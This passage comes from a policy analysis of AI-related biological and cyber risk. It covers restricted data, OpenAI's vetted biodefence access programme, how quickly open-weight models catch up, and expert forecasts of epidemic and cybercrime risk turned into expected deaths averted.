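Leaving data out of training therefore protects a released model mainly against people who cannot get the data elsewhere. This makes the proposal to restrict access to the data more useful, because each measure strengthens the other. Restrictions can do little about data already on the internet, because copies cannot be recalled. They would help most with data that nobody has produced yet, and publicly funded robotic laboratories may soon produce a great deal of it.

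The proposal would also hinder defenders. A team designing antibodies wants to know which mutations would make them ineffective, which is close to the information the proposal would restrict. Vetting takes time, and a small laboratory might give up. The proposal is reasonable if reviewers keep the restricted category as narrow as promised and make decisions in days instead of months.

### Trusted access in practice

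OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, through which the company will also serve Britain's new Lab, is an example of vetted access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, selected US government and allied bodies with approved health or biodefence missions can request access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, while other teams can apply for sponsored access and help launching a defensive tool. The first participants included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen DNA orders.

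OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and from small and medium-sized companies, among others. Applicants must explain what they will build, why AI would help and how the public would benefit. The form also has sections on biosecurity, on security and access controls, and on whether the team is ready for the work. Successful applicants can use the model for free.

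OpenAI lists monitoring and enforcement among its general safeguards for biology, but neither of the two programme pages explains how it checks what participants do after admission. In its biodefence action plan, the company reserves the right to narrow or revoke access. The programme pages mention no notice period or appeal, and OpenAI says it cannot give detailed feedback to teams it turns down.

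No one has published a rate of misuse by vetted users, so we can't tell how well the vetting works. An honest participant's account could also be stolen. CSIS notes that Chinese state-linked hackers have used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data elsewhere. The company can limit the damage by recording use, flagging unusual requests and cutting off an account quickly, none of which is possible with an open-weight model. In this respect, access through a company's servers is safer than giving the same laboratory a copy of the weights.

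OpenAI also wants the programme's participants to share their findings early and to license or distribute their projects for the greatest public benefit, and it gives priority to those with a clear plan for doing so. That is right for a forecasting tool, but a participant who discovers how to evade a diagnostic test should withhold that finding. A programme like this therefore needs to review what participants publish as well as check who joins.

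Critics object that trusted access lets private companies choose the world's defenders, and that poorer countries will get access last. The objection has some force, because the government route is for the United States and its allies, and a health ministry elsewhere would have to use the general route. A country without access gets no head start on attackers, since both get the capability when an equivalent open-weight model appears.

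OpenAI can reply that applicants anywhere in the world may qualify for free use, and that it has extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines against threats such as Ebola. Patched software and new vaccines can also reach countries without access to the model, but the Covid-19 vaccines developed in 2020 reached poor countries late, so this argument is stronger for software than for medicine.

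Governments could press for published criteria, a right of appeal and some reserved access for regional health organisations. Open-weight models would remain useful for less dangerous work, since a country can run them privately.

### Would the capability spread anyway?

The strongest defence of state-funded research on this point is that it adds little to what commercial developers already spread. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over who should get Anthropic's model irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just issued a warning, which Uren read as an admission that nobody could keep such capabilities from attackers.

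That was slightly premature, given how far GLM-5.2 was behind Mythos Preview at the time, but later releases support the general point. The developers do not seem to need government secrets. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the success of Moonshot's July model to scaling known methods, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. If one stopped, the others would probably continue.

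The lag gives an estimate of c in the break-even rule, the share of a leak's harm that would not have happened anyway. Suppose a leaked cyber capability would do harm at a steady rate for five years, and an open-weight model would provide the same capability after five months. Only the harm in the first five of the 60 months is then due to the leak, so c is about 0.08. If no other source would appear within the five years, c would be 1, and the highest chance of a leak the programme could tolerate would be only about a twelfth as large. The early months might well be the most harmful, because defenders would be least prepared, so 0.08 is probably too low even for cyber.

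The argument fails for classified threat data, because a commercial developer cannot train a model on secret records of weaknesses in power stations or on a government's studies of particular pathogens. CSIS emphasises that national laboratories can also generate data that exist nowhere else. If somebody steals a model trained on such material, the few months' lag of general models does not show when attackers would otherwise have had it. The government should protect that model as carefully as the data and keep it on an isolated machine.

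It is also doubtful for purpose-built biological models, because every lag in the table comes from a language model. The little evidence on biology also comes from a language model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by SaferAI, a non-profit, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological as well as cyber tasks. A model trained on unusual pathogen data could stay unique for much longer, since a rival with plenty of chips would still lack the data. However, academics openly release many protein-design tools, so a public laboratory that trains another ordinary one adds very little danger.

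Companies would not produce some findings. There is no obvious market for learning which changes would help a rare virus spread between mammals, which is why governments funded the bird flu experiments. Supporters of public compute therefore cannot argue both that companies would never pay for a discovery and that companies would soon spread the same discovery anyway. Both arguments can hold for repairs to volunteer-run software, where commercial AI already finds the flaws but nobody has enough reason to pay for fixing them. For research that creates new knowledge about making a pathogen more dangerous, the stronger the case that only the state would fund it, the more the state is to blame for a leak.

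## Forecasts: what experts expect of the risk and of the safeguards

In early 2025, the median biosecurity expert in the largest survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, and thought more capable AI could raise it about fivefold. The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the increase, but those safeguards did not include public compute. Cybersecurity practitioners expect AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers even more.

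### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Of the experts, 59 percent had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by WISH Pittsburgh.

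Participants estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. They answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI models would prove able to do in early 2026, and under assumptions about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
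| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The first safeguard combined a rule that frontier models must be closed with protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The second was a legal requirement in major economies for DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The headline figure covers both safeguards together, so it doesn't show what screening would achieve alone.

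The first safeguard is no longer possible for today's models, because capable open-weight models are already public and nobody can recall them. Screening is still practical despite gaps in the software and in American policy, and it needs little compute.

### What happened when AI passed the test

Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI has probably met another of the 13 conditions, which is strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

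In a later survey, conducted after August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question, in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. The median was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5 percent.

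The two panels may have differed in other ways, and the experts in the first survey may also have taken a high test score as a sign of everything else AI would be able to do by 2028. A high score is less alarming without evidence of success in the laboratory.

After learning the laboratory trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. When the institute asked them to imagine a future trial in which half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median rose to 1.3 percent, close to the first study's 1.25 percent for AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza.

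Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter at 1 percent or more, which is 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group. The institute counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so only part of this risk comes from weapons.

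### From percentages to deaths

The first study's figures imply a minimum number of deaths that the safeguards would avert:

(1.25% − 0.4%) × 100,000 deaths = 850 expected deaths averted a year

This is a minimum because the study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and an epidemic could kill far more people than that. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million deaths, the same safeguards would avert about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

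The answer varies much more from one forecaster to another. The table below uses the range of opinion from the later survey, on the assumption that every forecaster expects AI and the safeguards to change the risk in the same proportions as the median expert did.

| Forecaster's starting estimate | Deaths averted a year, 100,000 per epidemic | Deaths averted a year, 2.5 million per epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
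| 0.005% (25th percentile) | 14 | 350 |
| 0.3% (median) | 850 | 21,000 |
| 1% (75th percentile) | 2,800 | 71,000 |

All six figures are conditional on AI letting half of non-experts make influenza, and no trial has found anything like that. Without that condition, the median risk of 0.3 percent amounts to 300 expected deaths a year for an event of the minimum size, which is the most any safeguard could avert.

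Righetti reached broadly similar probabilities with a different method. He broke a lone attack into stages, estimated each from past cases, interviews and forecasts, and multiplied the estimates. In his model, AI that coaches people through laboratory work and planning raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

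Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.6 percent and 8,000 deaths with AI help, but their death estimates ranged from 550 to 250,000.

### Forecasts about cyber attack and defence

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent survey of the balance between cyber attack and defence. This American survey questioned 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 42 of them answered the section on cybersecurity. Of those 42, 88 percent expected AI to improve cyber defence significantly or more, but 57 percent expected it to tilt the balance towards attackers. These answers are compatible, since defenders can get much better while attackers improve faster. Respondents worried most about the speed of attacks, the lower skill needed to carry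 them out and their number.

Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Just over half (52 percent) thought AI favoured attack, 24 percent saw a rough balance and 12 percent thought it favoured defence. Asked which single use of AI would most reduce the threat, 36 percent chose disease surveillance and early warning, while DNA screening and faster countermeasures got 20 percent each. This fits the theoretical case for detection over faster vaccine design, though only nine people chose surveillance and early warning.

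The cyber result is also shaky. Even a random sample of 42 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true share expecting attackers to gain could be below half. The researchers recruited through professional networks rather than at random, and acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who already considered AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

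The National Academies reached a compatible conclusion in June 2026 after consulting experts, though it did not ask them for probabilities. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises the conclusion that AI will make cybersecurity worse at first but could strengthen it in the long run with enough investment and coordination. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers gain before defenders do. The National Academies' remedies include better software, stronger security practices and faster responses to threats, so the long-run improvement depends on more than better AI.

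*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a larger project by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey in May and June 2026 about the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid case, experts saw a one in four chance of $93 billion or more.

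Many respondents expected deception to drive these losses, through fake voices and videos or personalised messages. Public compute used to find software flaws would do little to stop such deception. The figures also mostly measure ordinary crime, which can grow for years without causing a catastrophe.

The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent, compared with 35 percent among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Government spending aimed only at stopping attackers would not address those errors.

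*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates cyber risk in more detail. It divides AI-assisted attacks into nine models and uses a Delphi study to estimate their parts, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The results are tentative and cover only attacks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

None of these surveys included a question about how publicly funded compute would affect biological or cyber risk. The closest question, from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, was about partnerships between AI developers and the US national laboratories, which respondents expected to have a moderate effect. Many respondents also thought that data systems limited the US military's use of AI more than compute did. Overall, the survey identified speed of response, law and coordination as the biggest gaps in defence against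 AI threats. These answers do not support the premise that defenders lack compute, but most of them were not about biosecurity laboratories or hospital networks.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Forecasters can predict AI progress much too late, as both the experts and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study did for the virology test. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. The main exception was a cyber benchmark, on which forecasters expected a score of 62 percent and the best model scored 82 percent.

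By contrast, forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of them to complete the core tasks in Active Site's trial, but 5.2 percent did. Virologists expected 40 percent, while superforecasters came closest with 16 percent. The same kind of forecaster can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's test scores will rise and overestimate how much those scores will change what people can do. A forecast of biological risk depends on both judgements, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

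In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their forecasts into annual risks. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, the annual risk up to 2030 was 0.04 percent based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.18 percent based on the experts'. There were only 14 experts, and people who work on biosecurity may also have chosen the field because they were already worried.

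The gap between superforecasters and experts widened for more extreme events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* gives median probabilities of human extinction from an engineered pathogen of 0.01 percent among superforecasters and 1 percent among experts. Either the experts knew more or the field attracts pessimists, and the tournament results don't show which. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Pessimists entering the field can't fully explain the gap, because the superforecasters in the 2025 study largely agreed with the experts.

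Rare catastrophes give forecasters almost no feedback. If the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, there is a 97 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 86 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would need to see about 250 years without a catastrophe before the lower one became 20 times as credible as the higher.

Smaller cyber events can provide feedback on forecasts sooner, but a single result is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4 percent chance of a disruptive attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country. No such attack happened, but that would not clearly have shown a 20 percent forecast to be wrong either.

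Faster surveys would at least stop forecasts from going out of date within months. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of AI models that estimate risks in minutes. In one comparison, the AI panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. This result reflects the disagreement between human panels as much as the quality of the AI. AI models that imitate experts may also repeat their mistakes.

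### Using an uncertain probability

A government that distrusts all these numbers still has to decide whether to fund a programme. Its choice implies a judgement about whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost, even if it never names a probability. Righetti likewise expects that people will have to make high-stakes decisions about AI under uncertainty they can't remove. In practice, the government needs to judge how low the risk would have to be to change its decision.

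Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. At that value, the British government's £100 million ($134 million) for its AI Biosecurity Lab is worth spending if the Lab averts 16 expected deaths, or four a year for four years. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the Lab would have to cut the annual chance of one by 0.004 percentage points to avert four expected deaths a year.

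The median forecaster puts the risk at 0.3 percent, so the Lab would have to remove a little over 1 percent of that risk, which seems achievable. For a forecaster who puts the risk at 1 percent, removing 0.4 percent of it would be enough. For one who puts it at 0.005 percent, the Lab would have to remove 80 percent of it, which is not plausible for a single laboratory. But if an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, even this forecaster would need the Lab to remove only about 3 percent of the risk.

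The calculation counts deaths worldwide. Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so if deaths were spread evenly and the government counted only British ones, the Lab would have to remove more than 100 percent of the median risk for an epidemic of the minimum size, or about 6 percent for one that killed 2.5 million people. Any risk the Lab adds through a leak or an accident must be subtracted from the reduction it achieves.
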